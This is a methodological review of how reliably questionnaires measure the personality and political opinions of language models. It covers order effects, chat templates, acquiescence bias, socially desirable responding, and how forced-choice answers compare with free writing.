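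Negating statements exposes a model that says "Yes" to everything, which ordinary rewording can miss. Such a model gets a perfect consistency score when only the layout changes, but zero when the statement is negated. It would also look stable in Huang and colleagues' experiment, which had no negated versions.

Negating an item is a stricter reversal than replacing it with an antonym. Someone who denies being talkative has to accept "I am not talkative", but may reasonably deny being quiet as well. A model that rejects both "is talkative" and "tends to be quiet" could therefore be describing something in between, which a yes/no format gives it no way to express.

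### The order of the questions and earlier answers

In a single conversation, a model's earlier answers are part of its input for the next question. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters with a framework called PERSIST. According to the abstract, it covers 25 open models with 1 to 685 billion parameters and over 2 million responses, though the methods section lists 27 open models and two Claude models. They used the BFI and the Short Dark Triad, and varied the order and wording of the questions, the persona, step-by-step reasoning and the conversation history.

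In the main experiment, the team asked the questions one at a time in 250 random orders, at temperature 0, and calculated the standard deviation of each question's answers across the orders. Larger models' answers varied less, but even models above 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. Part of the difference may be a ceiling effect, since larger models also gave more extreme answers, which had less room to vary.

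The standard deviation of 0.3 points is for single questions, and a trait score averages several of them. If the shifts on eight questions were independent, the trait score's standard deviation would be 0.3/√8, or about 0.11 points. If all eight shifted together, it would stay at 0.3, which is plausible when an early answer affects every later one. Even 0.11 matters for a gap of 0.25 between two sibling models if each answered the questions in only one order.

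Tosato and colleagues also wrote 100 paraphrases of each question. Paraphrasing caused more variation than reordering in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, but made no significant difference in the 19 smaller ones. When they replaced items that only make sense for people, such as changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", the answers varied about as much as before.

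The team asked the questions either in one long conversation or in a fresh conversation each time. Keeping the conversation history made small models much less consistent under paraphrasing and large models more consistent. Perhaps the large models kept their later answers in line with their earlier ones, which would make a score steadier without making it more accurate. Asking each question separately, as Serapio-García and colleagues did, removes the order effect.

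Step-by-step reasoning increased variation in most cases, including in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight models, whose answers varied more at higher reasoning effort. The team ran these comparisons at a temperature of 0.6, so a reasoning model drew many random tokens before it answered, and some of the extra variation may come from that sampling rather than from question order. Either way, Olmo 3's sibling Think and Instruct models differ in whether they reason step by step, so one may need far more repetitions than the other for an equally precise score. The probability a model assigns to its answer doesn't indicate how consistent its answers will be, since reasoning often raised that probability while making the answers less consistent.

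Some evidence also points to stability. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models with assigned personas rated themselves repeatedly during long conversations, and their average self-ratings changed by at most 0.20 between the 6th and 18th turns. But observer ratings of the strongest personas fell by 2.7 to 4.0 over the same turns, so a model can evidently keep describing itself the same way while its behaviour changes.

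Huang and colleagues tested question order on GPT-3.5-Turbo, using 100 of their settings with the original order, one fixed shuffle and 100 random shuffles. They reported no significant difference. However, average extraversion was 4.11 in the original order and 3.94 in the random orders, while average neuroticism was 2.27 in the original order and 2.44 in the random orders. With 100 settings per order and the spreads they report, an ordinary t-test would give a p-value of about 0.005 for each gap. They report p-values of 0.05 and 0.36, and give no details that would explain the discrepancy. It is therefore safer to conclude only that the experiment found no large order effect.

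### Why Huang and Shu disagree

Huang and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores were reliable, while Shu and colleagues concluded that the usual way of prompting models cannot measure them reliably. Huang and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the models in the other study were smaller and less capable. This explains part of the disagreement, and Shu and colleagues' own results support it. The two teams hardly disagree about layout on GPT-3.5, the one model they both tested, which kept between 91% and 97% of its answers under seven of Shu and colleagues' eight layout changes and 84% under the other.

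They also measured different things. Shu and colleagues counted individual answers that changed, whereas Huang and colleagues compared average trait scores. If five answers go up by a point and five go down by a point, all ten have changed but the average is the same. Each of Huang and colleagues' comparisons also averages over hundreds of other settings. This shows whether an instruction has a general effect, but not how far the scores from one particular prompt might be from the average, which a researcher who uses a single prompt needs to know.

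For that purpose, the spread across all 2,500 settings is more useful, and it is less reassuring.

| Respondent | Standard deviation, across the five traits |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.38–0.44 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.46–0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65–0.78 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.72–0.87 |
| People (differences between individuals) | 0.7–0.9 |

Huang and colleagues compared the variation in each model's scores across prompts with the variation among people. GPT-3.5-Turbo varied less than people do, while GPT-4-Turbo and the 8B Llama varied about as much. Outlying settings, which made up 5.6% of the total for GPT-4-Turbo, account for some of its spread. The human comparison is too lenient for fine-tunes of one base model, because a standard deviation of 0.4 is small beside the differences between people but larger than many of the gaps between fine-tunes that a researcher might want to explain.

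*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a systematic review, calls the reliability findings mixed and says they depend on the construct, test format, prompting and model. This is fair, though "mixed" can suggest that the favourable and unfavourable results conflict more than they do.

### Can rigid answer matching explain the instability?

A model may give the same answer in different words, and a crude scoring script may then record a change. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this accounts for much of the prompt sensitivity reported in the literature. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Google's Gemma 2 scored from 25% to 90% depending on the template when they graded it by comparing the probabilities of the listed options, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points.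 When another model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation was about half a percentage point. For four open models, this change in grading raised the average rank correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

This criticism applies most strongly to Shu and colleagues, who read a single token. In their experiment, the base version of Llama 2 13B always gave a valid answer when a line break followed "Answer:", and never when a single space did. That difference is not a change of personality. Ahnert and colleagues found that classified free text agrees better across layouts than first-token probabilities do, which also supports this criticism.

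The criticism doesn't apply to PERSIST. Tosato and colleagues told the models to reply with one digit and discarded at most 0.35% of runs for invalid answers, so the answers varied because the models gave different digits.

*The Unsampled Truth* found that answers from the 8B and 14B Qwen3 models moved by about 0.6 scale steps between equivalent prompts. Unreadable answers aren't the cause, because the models put only 0.1% and 2.2% of their probability on anything other than a listed option. The paper measured option probabilities rather than written answers, and it leaves open whether the artifacts would be as large with another method.

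Benchmarks are also limited as evidence about questionnaires. A capable model will usually find the correct answer to a science question however it is phrased, and switching from one wrong answer to another doesn't change its accuracy. A Likert item has no correct answer to keep the model's responses consistent, and a switch from 4 to 3 always changes the score. Even on the benchmarks, human checkers found that the answers were all right or all wrong across the 12 templates for only 73% of questions. Hua and colleagues have shown that a poor method of reading answers can create instability, and researchers should rule that out first, but their results don't show that personality scores are stable.

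### One item in two chat templates

So far, a careful researcher could solve the problem by giving both siblings the same set of prompts. With chat templates, that isn't always possible. Suppose sibling A learned from examples with plain headings, while sibling B learned from examples with special role markers and a default system prompt. The same BFI item then reaches them like this:

| Part of the input | Sibling A's template | Sibling B's template |
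|---|---|---|
| Opening | The heading "Instruction" | A marker that opens the system prompt, then "You are a helpful assistant.", then a marker that closes it |
| Before the item | A line break | A marker that opens the user's turn |
| Item | "Answer from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly): I see myself as someone who is talkative." | The same text |
| After the item | The heading "Response" | A marker that closes the user's turn and one that opens the assistant's turn |

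The researcher wrote the same sentence for models A and B, but the models received different inputs because their templates differ. Using A's template for both would put B at a disadvantage, and a third template would be unfamiliar to both.

Shu and colleagues found that the same small change to a prompt can alter one model's answers far more than those of a related model. When they replaced "Answer:" with "Response:" at the end of the prompt, the chat version of Llama 2 13B kept 83% of its answers and its base model kept 54%. For the 7B models, the chat version kept 67% and the base model 17%. The experiment compared base models with their own chat versions, and the edit was much smaller than a change of template, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be between two chat fine-tunes.

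An invented example shows what this could do to a comparison. Suppose the two siblings get these extraversion scores:

| | A's template | B's template |
|---|---|---|
| Sibling A | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Sibling B | 3.5 | 3.7 |

With each model in its own template, A scores 0.2 points higher than B. With both in A's template, A scores 0.4 higher, and with both in B's, A scores 0.1 lower. These comparisons answer different questions. Giving each model its own template and default system prompt shows how the two released models behave for ordinary users, since that is what users get, but it measures the combined effect of weights, template and system prompt. To attribute the difference to the trained weights alone, a researcher would want it to have the same sign whichever template the models share, and here it doesn't.

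The system prompt is the easier part to control. If both templates have a place for one, researchers can replace the defaults with the same text. This is worth doing because a system prompt can act as a persona instruction. When Tosato and colleagues told models to answer as a teacher, scores on desirable traits rose and the answers varied less. "You are a helpful assistant" is a milder instruction, but if only one sibling receives it, it could affect that sibling's score and how much the score moves. The markers are harder to equalise, and the only complete solution is to train the siblings with one shared template. Researchers who make their own variants can do that, but those who compare public releases have to run each sibling in both templates and report all four scores.

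## Can a habit of choosing one end of the scale look like a trait?

Even when two fine-tunes receive the same text, one may tend to agree with items and the other to disagree. On a scale where every item describes a talkative person, the first will score as more extraverted. Reverse-keyed items are the traditional defence against this. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff used them in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* and estimated that most of the variation between language models comes from this kind of tendency.

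### Separating the trait from the bias

They describe each answer as a sum:

answer = *m* + *k* × (*t* − *m*) + *b* + error

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a five-point scale) and *t* is the respondent's trait level. The keying *k* is +1 for a forward-keyed item, on which agreement indicates more of the trait, and −1 for a reverse-keyed item. The response bias *b* is positive for a respondent who leans towards the top of the scale and negative for one who leans towards the bottom. It is not multiplied by *k* because the lean is the same whatever the item says.

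If we leave out the error, a model with an extraversion of 4 and a bias of +0.5 averages 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5 on items like "is talkative" and 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 on items like "tends to be quiet". The trait raises the first average by 1 and lowers the second by 1, while the bias raises both by 0.5.

That difference is enough to separate the two. Call the mean answer to the forward-keyed items *F*, and the mean answer to the reverse-keyed items, before any flipping, *R*. The equation gives *F* = *t* + *b* and *R* = 2*m* − *t* + *b*. Subtracting one from the other removes *b*, and adding them removes *t*:

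*t* = *m* + (*F* − *R*)/2

*b* = (*F* + *R*)/2 − *m*

For the model above, the trait estimate is 3 + (4.5 − 2.5)/2 = 4 and the bias is (4.5 + 2.5)/2 − 3 = 0.5. A model that answers 4 to every item gets a trait estimate of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1. With only forward-keyed items, it would have scored 4 and looked fairly extraverted.

Across a group of respondents, the correlation between *F* and *R* shows whether trait or bias varies more. It is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those with a high *F* then have a low *R*, and positive if they differ mainly in bias, which moves *F* and *R* in the same direction. When trait and bias are independent, the covariance of *F* and *R* is the variance of *b* minus the variance of *t*. With enough items for the errors to average out, bias accounts for (1 + *r*)/2 of the sum of the two variances, where *r* is the correlation.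 A correlation of −1 therefore means that only the trait varies, 0 means that trait and bias vary equally, and +1 means that only bias varies.

### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

The IPIP-NEO-300 suits this test because 40% to 60% of each trait's items are reverse-keyed. Meyer and colleagues gave it to 56 instruction-tuned models: 46 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and 10 proprietary ones, including Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini models. They presented each item in a new chat at temperature 0, using the same wording people see. The human answers came from an existing archive of 20,993 respondents.

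| Trait | Correlation of *F* and *R*, 56 models | Without five constant responders | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

The correlations for models and people have opposite signs on every trait. For neuroticism, the correlation is +0.68 among the models, which gives a bias share of (1 + 0.68)/2 = 84%, and −0.82 among people, which gives 9%. Across the five traits, the shares are 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people. Five models, including one with 30 billion parameters, gave the same number for all 300 items, but removing them weakens the correlations without changing any sign.

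Among the open-weight models, larger ones were only slightly less biased. The correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count was between −0.14 and −0.25, and it was not significant for any trait. The proprietary models were less biased than the open-weight ones. Their bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice the median person's on openness and extraversion. This comparison makes the models look somewhat less biased than they are, because one person's measured bias includes careless and inconsistent answers, which a model at temperature 0 does not give in the same way. Both groups of models were consistently more biased than the average answers of many people, in which such noise cancels.

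### Consistency without a trait

Meyer and colleagues tested whether a questionnaire's reliability coefficient would reveal the problem. They added 24 instruments on risk taking, for a total of 29. Some were questionnaires and others were choices between gambles. For the gambles, the equivalent of a reverse-keyed item is a choice with the risky option under the other label. For each instrument, they flipped the answers to reverse-keyed items and calculated the average correlation between items.

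Among the models, that average depended almost entirely on the share of reverse-keyed items, with a correlation of −0.95 across the 29 instruments. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, answers to different items correlated at 0.61 on average, and Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of internal consistency, was 0.85 to 0.96, above the 0.7 that researchers commonly accept. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was close to zero and alpha was sometimes negative. When people answered the same instruments, the correlation with the share of reverse-keyed items was much weaker, at −0.41, so the instruments' subject matter is unlikely to explain the pattern.

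This happens because flipping a reverse-keyed answer turns the +*b* in the equation into −*b*. Two forward-keyed items share both the trait and the bias, so they correlate strongly when the bias varies widely between models. A forward-keyed item and a flipped one share the trait but have opposite biases, which lowers their correlation. Models that differed only in how readily they agree would therefore produce an excellent alpha on an all-forward scale.

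The link survived several checks:

- The team varied whether earlier items stayed in view, whether they read generated text or option probabilities, and whether the options ran in the usual order or in reverse. Over ten conditions, the correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95.
- Splitting the models at 7.5 billion parameters changed it by at most 0.09.
- Reverse-keyed items often contain a "not", which language models handle badly. Dropping those items from the IPIP-NEO-300 moved the correlations between *F* and *R* by at most 0.08.

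The option-order check can't separate a preference for agreeing from a preference for the last option. If a model prefers a certain position in the list, reversing the options turns its bias from +*b* to −*b*. When this happens to every model, the spread of biases stays the same, and so does the correlation. The check therefore shows that the problem exists in both orders, but not that each model favours the same end of the scale in both. Meyer and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, reversing the answer scale on half of an instrument's items. This should cancel a preference for a position or a number, but not for the word "agree".

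### What bias does to the gap between two siblings

A scale score mixes the two kinds of item. Forward-keyed items average *t* + *b*, and reverse-keyed items average *t* − *b* after flipping. If a share *q* of the items is reverse-keyed, the score is

(1 − *q*)(*t* + *b*) + *q*(*t* − *b*) = *t* + (1 − 2*q*)*b*

Now take two hypothetical siblings with the same extraversion, 3.8. Sibling A has a bias of +0.4 and sibling B a bias of −0.2.

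| Share of reverse-keyed items | Sibling A | Sibling B | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all forward) | 4.2 | 3.6 | +0.6 |
| 0.25 | 4.0 | 3.7 | +0.3 |
| 0.5 (balanced) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 1 (all reverse) | 3.4 | 4.0 | −0.6 |

A researcher could make either sibling score as more extraverted by choosing the items. Running the questionnaire more often would not fix this, because repetition averages out random error, and Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias has a stable direction and size within an inventory. A hundred repetitions of the all-forward scale would still give a gap of 0.6, with a very small standard error. Paraphrasing the items also leaves the bias in place if each paraphrase keeps the keying of the original.

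The BFI-44 falls between these cases, and where it falls depends on the trait. The item counts below come from the scoring key on the *Big Five Inventory (BFI)* sheet in *Self Report Measures for Love and Compassion Research*. The last column gives the false gap between siblings A and B.

| BFI-44 trait | Reverse-keyed items | Share of the bias left in the score | False gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2 of 10 | 60% | 0.36 |
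| Extraversion | 3 of 8 | 25% | 0.15 |
| Neuroticism | 3 of 8 | 25% | 0.15 |
| Agreeableness | 4 of 9 | 11% | 0.07 |
| Conscientiousness | 4 of 9 | 11% | 0.07 |

Openness is by far the most exposed to this bias. In *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, Soto and John (2017) attribute the imbalance in its items to English having many more adjectives for high than for low intellectual and creative interests. Most items in every row are forward-keyed, so a positive bias raises all five scores, including neuroticism. If one fine-tune scores higher than another on all five traits, and by the most on openness, a difference in bias is a likely explanation.

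The table also helps interpret the 81–90% figure, which compares the variance of *b* with the variance of *t* and doesn't directly describe the trait scores that a study would publish. On the IPIP-NEO-300, 27 of the 60 neuroticism items are reverse-keyed, so only a tenth of the bias gets into the score. Because variance depends on the square of that tenth, bias accounts for about 5% of the variance that trait and bias together give the scores, rather than 84%. On the openness scale of the BFI-44, the same calculation gives about 70%, if the models vary there as they do on the longer inventory. A difference found with a nearly balanced inventory is therefore much harder to attribute to bias than one found with an unbalanced inventory.

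Soto and John gave every scale of the BFI-2 equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items, so that acquiescence, the tendency to agree or disagree with everything, cancels out in the scale score. It still affects the answers to single items. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* reports that statistical models of the item answers needed a separate factor for acquiescence. An opinion question that stands alone has no reverse-keyed item to offset the bias, so all of it stays in the score.

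Researchers who already have BFI-44 answers can give the forward and reverse means equal weight, as in the formula for *t* above. The drawback for openness is that half of the estimate then depends on just two items. A one-step change in either one moves the estimate by 0.25 points, compared with 0.1 in ordinary scoring.

Equal weighting also relies on the bias adding the same amount to every answer. If a model instead picks a fixed option some of the time, its score stays too close to the midpoint, as it does after averaging both option orders. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their equation leaves out tendencies to choose the middle or the extremes of the scale.

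### Do siblings differ in bias?

The 56 models come from many families, so the shares of variance due to bias and trait may be different among fine-tunes of one base model. If the bias comes mostly from pretraining, these siblings inherit a similar bias, which cancels out when they are compared. But their traits may also be more alike, and the bias share depends on the ratio of the two variances. For example, if the variances in the panel were 0.21 for bias and 0.04 for trait, bias would account for 84% of the total. If sharing a base model cut the bias variance by nine tenths and the trait variance by half, bias would account for 51%. Under other assumptions, the bias share could just as easily be higher among siblings than in the panel. Several of the 56 models are also different sizes of the same release, so they are less independent than 56 separate respondents, and the panel's estimates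 are less certain than its confidence intervals imply.

Meyer and colleagues doubt that the familiar side effects of post-training explain the bias. Training a model to please its users should make it agree too much, but some models in the panel leaned towards the top of the scale and others towards the bottom. However, the team tested no base models, and different post-training could push models in different directions. At least one response habit differs among fine-tunes of one base model, since reversing the answer scale shifted the answers of some of Williams and colleagues' OpinionGPT adapters more than twice as far as those of others.

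Earlier work had found a bias in one direction only. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) subtracted the flipped mean of the reverse-keyed items from the mean of the forward-keyed ones, which gives 2*b* in the notation used here. On a 50-item inventory, this difference averaged about zero across a million people. It was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so *b* was 0.3 for GPT-4 and 0.75 for the other two. GPT-4's difference was within the human range but higher than 89% of respondents'.

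*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) concludes the opposite, that in English the models lean towards the word "no", whichever meaning it has. Braun asked five models questions about legal texts, for example whether they agreed that a contract clause was valid, and in another version whether they disagreed. His published counts don't support his conclusion. A consistent respondent says "no" to exactly one of the two versions, so over 3,394 English questions the "no" answers should add up to 3,394. For four of the five models they add up to between 2,374 and 2,712, which means that these models said "yes" to both versions more often than "no" to both. Only GPT-4o said "no" to both more often, and only slightly, with a total of 3,453. Braun compared every "no" with choices of the second option in a neutral version, although a "no" to "do you disagree" corresponds to the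 first.

By the same count, all five models leaned towards "yes" in Polish. In German, two leaned towards "yes" and three towards "no", one of them by a single answer. A researcher who compares siblings therefore has to estimate each one's bias on the questionnaire and in the language used, rather than assume a direction or borrow a correction from another study. Even an estimate from the same model on another questionnaire may be unreliable, since Meyer and colleagues found that biases agreed less well between types of instrument than within one type.

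### Answers chosen to look good

Socially desirable responding means choosing the answer that makes a good impression instead of the accurate one. It differs from leaning towards one end of the scale, and reverse-keyed items do not expose it, because a respondent who wants to seem sociable agrees with "is talkative" and disagrees with "tends to be quiet", just as a real extravert would. In the equation above, its effect is included in *t*. Even the 10–19% of variance that the panel's results leave for the trait may therefore partly reflect differences in how strongly models favour attractive answers.

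Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found this habit in models from 2023 and early 2024 by varying the number of items per prompt. When GPT-4 received 20 items at once instead of one, its average neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02, while its other four scores rose by 0.73 to 0.96 points. If GPT-4 had only become more likely to agree, its neuroticism score on forward-keyed items would have risen too. The shift remained, at about half its size, when the researchers reworded every item so that agreement indicated less of the trait.

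They attribute the shift to the models recognising that they are taking a personality test. Given five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking one had about the same effect on its scores as showing it five items together. The number of items per prompt can therefore change a comparison between fine-tunes if post-training has made one of them more inclined to give socially desirable answers.

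Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured how much a questionnaire allows socially desirable answering. They had nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families answer as 50 invented people with known Big Five profiles. They asked each model to answer honestly in one condition and to make a really good impression in the other. On ordinary rating items, the instruction to make a good impression shifted scores in the desirable direction for every model on every trait, and all 45 shifts were significant.

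The team then put the same 60 statements into 30 pairs. The statements in each pair described different traits but were almost equally desirable, and the model had to indicate which fitted better and by how much. Only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant. In this format, a respondent can't claim both virtues and a general tendency to agree can't affect the answer, although a preference for the left or right statement still could.

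Paired comparisons also have drawbacks. Their scores matched the invented people's profiles less closely than ratings did, perhaps partly because 30 comparisons give fewer answers than 60 ratings. Simply counting how often each trait is chosen also gives every respondent the same total, so no fine-tune could score higher than another on every trait. Okada and colleagues solved this with item response theory, which estimates trait levels from a statistical model of each item. That method needs many respondents, and here the invented people filled that role. Because the models were told to fake, the experiment shows how much faking can distort ratings, but not how distorted a model's ordinary answers are.

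The bias *b* is an artefact when the aim is to measure character, but desirability is harder to classify. Post-training that makes a model present itself more favourably has changed its behaviour, and a balanced questionnaire may detect that change correctly. Reporting it as five separate changes in personality would be a mistake.

### Differences in single judgements

Even with this bias removed, models may still differ in how they judge particular things. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) looked for such differences in ratings of words instead of self-descriptions. Wulff also worked on the study of 56 models. Ten open-weight models from eight providers rated more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how positive or how masculine or feminine a word is, and repeated each rating five times. The researchers split the variance in the ratings into four parts: the word's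 average across models, the model's average across words, the model's judgement of that particular word, and the variation between repetitions.

Response bias, as Meyer and colleagues use the term, shows up in a model's average rating. Each model's own judgements of particular words accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for positivity to 34.0% for gender association, while agreement among the models accounted for 32.1%.

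Some of the 16.9% may still be a habit of using the scale. Suppose most models rate one word 2 and another 6, and one model rates them 1 and 7. Its average is the same as theirs, so its wider spread counts as judgement of the words, even though it ranks them the same way. Kriegmair and Wulff have some evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. A model's deviations on one scale were 1.7 to 3.4 times easier to predict from its own deviations on the other 13 scales than from another model's. If the models only stretched or compressed the same consensus, another model's deviations should have predicted them about as well.

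A bigger limitation is that each scale had only one wording, so a judgement that would disappear under a paraphrase still counts in full. The five repetitions only remove the randomness of sampling. The ten models also had different pretraining, while fine-tunes of one base model share theirs, so the figure for such fine-tunes could be considerably lower.

The two studies are more compatible than their headline numbers suggest. A trait score averages dozens of items, so a model's particular judgements can cancel out when some are above the consensus and others below. Two sibling models could have the same balanced extraversion score and still give reliably different answers to "is talkative" and "generates a lot of enthusiasm". An item-by-item comparison over several paraphrases could detect that difference.

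## Do forced choices match what a model writes freely?

Even a balanced questionnaire, asked in many wordings, only measures how a model answers questionnaires. People mostly use language models for writing and advice, so if two fine-tunes of the same base model answer a questionnaire differently, a researcher will want to know whether they would also write different essays or recommend different actions.

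### Kinds of answer format

| Format | What the model receives | What the researcher records |
|---|---|---|
| Picking under pressure | "The rich are too highly taxed", four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and an order to pick one | The option |
| Picking with a way out | The same without the order, or with an extra option such as "no opinion" | The option, or the fact that the model took the way out |
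| Paired statements | Two equally attractive self-descriptions, such as "keeps promises" and "enjoys new ideas" | Which one fits better |
| Choosing an action | Somebody's problem and four things they could do about it | The action |
| Writing freely | A request for a blog post about taxing the rich | The stance that a reader or a classifier finds in the text |

In psychology, "forced choice" usually means choosing between paired statements, a format meant to make flattering answers harder. Okada and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the desirability of each statement on a nine-point scale, and the ratings of the two statements in a pair never differed by more than 0.18 points. Raw trait counts from this format add up to the same total for every model, so post-training that makes one fine-tune more conscientious can also lower its agreeableness count.

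### The Political Compass study

The best-known comparison of forced-choice and free-text answers is *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024). It uses the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions, such as "All authority should be questioned". Each proposition has four answer options, none of them neutral, and the test places respondents on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Röttger and colleagues found 12 earlier papers that had given this test to language models. Ten had used prompts meant to make the model pick an option, and only three had tested robustness beyond repeating the same prompt.

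The team ran ten chat models at temperature 0. With no order to choose, even the most compliant model gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the propositions. They then tried four increasingly forceful instructions:

1. Answer only with the label.
2. You have to pick one of the four options.
3. You have to pick one, or I will lose my job.
4. You have to pick one, or I will lose my job and my grandmother will die.

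Stronger pressure did not reliably produce more valid answers. The Llama 2 chat models complied with the first two instructions but stopped once the instructions included threats. GPT-4 gave almost no valid answers under any instruction. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 always gave a valid answer, while Zephyr, fine-tuned from the same Mistral base, gave the most valid answers under the mildest instruction. The same instruction can therefore produce a full set of answers from one fine-tune and an incomplete set from its sibling.

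They then used the third instruction with the two models that answered most often, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 and a late-2023 version of GPT-3.5, and reworded the opening question in ten ways, for example "What is your view on the following proposition" instead of "What is your opinion". Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart, but each model's two most distant results were further apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump are on the test's 2020 chart.

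| Model | Question | Economic score (lower = further left) | Social score (lower = more libertarian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | "What is your perspective on…" | −3.6 | −5.2 |
| Mistral | "How do you perceive…" | −6.0 | −3.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | "State your opinion on…" | −3.2 | −4.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | "How do you perceive…" | −1.5 | −1.9 |

When the wording includes "perceive", Mistral's position is more left-wing and GPT-3.5's is less so, which means a comparison between the models also depends on the wording. Mistral switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 14 of the 62 propositions depending on the wording, and GPT-3.5 switched on 23.

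Finally, the team removed the answer options and wrote ten new prompts that asked for the model's opinion in a setting, such as a blog post, a podcast or a town hall meeting, and told it to take a clear stance. GPT-4 classified each reply as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in the open-ended one. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition.

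Röttger and colleagues also describe the change as ideological, because both models gave more right-leaning and more libertarian answers in the open-ended format. On the economic scale, about two thirds of the switches went from left to right. But a shift that runs only from "agree" to "disagree" looks more like a response bias that differs between the formats. Models that score as left-wing on a form have mostly agreed with left-wing propositions, so if they disagree more often in the open-ended format, most of their economic switches will be to the right. Asking negated versions of the 62 propositions in both formats could separate the two explanations.

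The open-ended answers were not much more consistent. Mistral's answers contradicted each other between settings on 10 propositions, and GPT-3.5's did on 13. Both counts are lower than in the multiple-choice format, but the team points out that a general tendency to disagree could explain the drop.

### Later studies of free writing

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They asked 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics and found that models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4o, answered relatively consistently whether a question was multiple-choice or open-ended. The choice of topics probably explains much of the disagreement, because the models were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving, and the Political Compass Test consists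 largely of controversial propositions. They also found that base models were more consistent than fine-tuned ones. Base models were about equally consistent on every topic, whereas fine-tuned models were much less consistent on some topics than on others. Fine-tunes of one base model could therefore differ in how much a change of format affects their answers, and on which topics.

*Revealing Fine-Grained Values and Opinions in Large Language Models* (2024, reprinted in *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science*, 2025) analyzes 156,000 responses to the same 62 propositions from six models under 420 prompt variations. Closed and open formats again gave different results. The study also groups similar sentences from the free text into recurring justifications. Different models often produced the same justifications, even when their stances differed. Two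 fine-tunes of one base model could therefore choose opposite answers on a questionnaire and still write much the same arguments.

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of free writing, and it builds its prompts from real users' requests instead of propositions. It combines 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues, each framed neutrally, positively or negatively. The experiments used 1,000 of the templates and five replies per prompt, from eight models in the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and GPT-4o families. The 70B Llama 3.1, one of the eight models tested, graded every reply on a five-step scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate label for refusals.

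On neutrally framed issues, every model had a clear default for more than 70% of the issues, meaning that at least half its replies on an issue received the same grade. The models also hardly differed from one another. Averaged over the issues, the two least similar models had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.02, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions of grades to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

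An average divergence of 0.02 could hide a difference that many readers would care about. If one model argues for a policy in 50% of its replies and against it in the rest, while another argues for it in 66%, the standard formula gives a divergence of 0.019. The models were close on some issues, such as same-sex marriage, where the share of replies in favour minus the share against ranged only from 0.91 to 0.95. But the largest Qwen model wrote much less critically than the others about internet restrictions in China and about China's political system.

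These studies don't show whether changing the format alters the ranking of models, which matters more for comparing fine-tunes of one base model than whether it alters each model's answers. Two other studies suggest that it can. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares closed, Likert and open-ended questions about gender and reports complete reversals in model rankings. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares direct statements with scenario-based items written to measure the same traits. Across models, scores from the two kinds of item correlated at −0.07 on average, so a model's score on one kind was almost no help in predicting its score on the other. The method of reading the answers made little difference, since scores from repeated sampling and probability-weighted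 scores correlated at 0.999 for the seven models that exposed their token probabilities.

A third 2026 study, *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas*, found agreement between formats. GPT-5.4 played 50 characters in 500 scenarios and either picked one of three strategies for handling emotion or rated all three from 1 to 5. Every significant correlation between a character's traits and its strategies kept its direction when the format changed. However, one model played all the characters, and their personalities were deliberately different. Fine-tunes of one base model are likely to differ less, so a format effect could more easily hide their differences.

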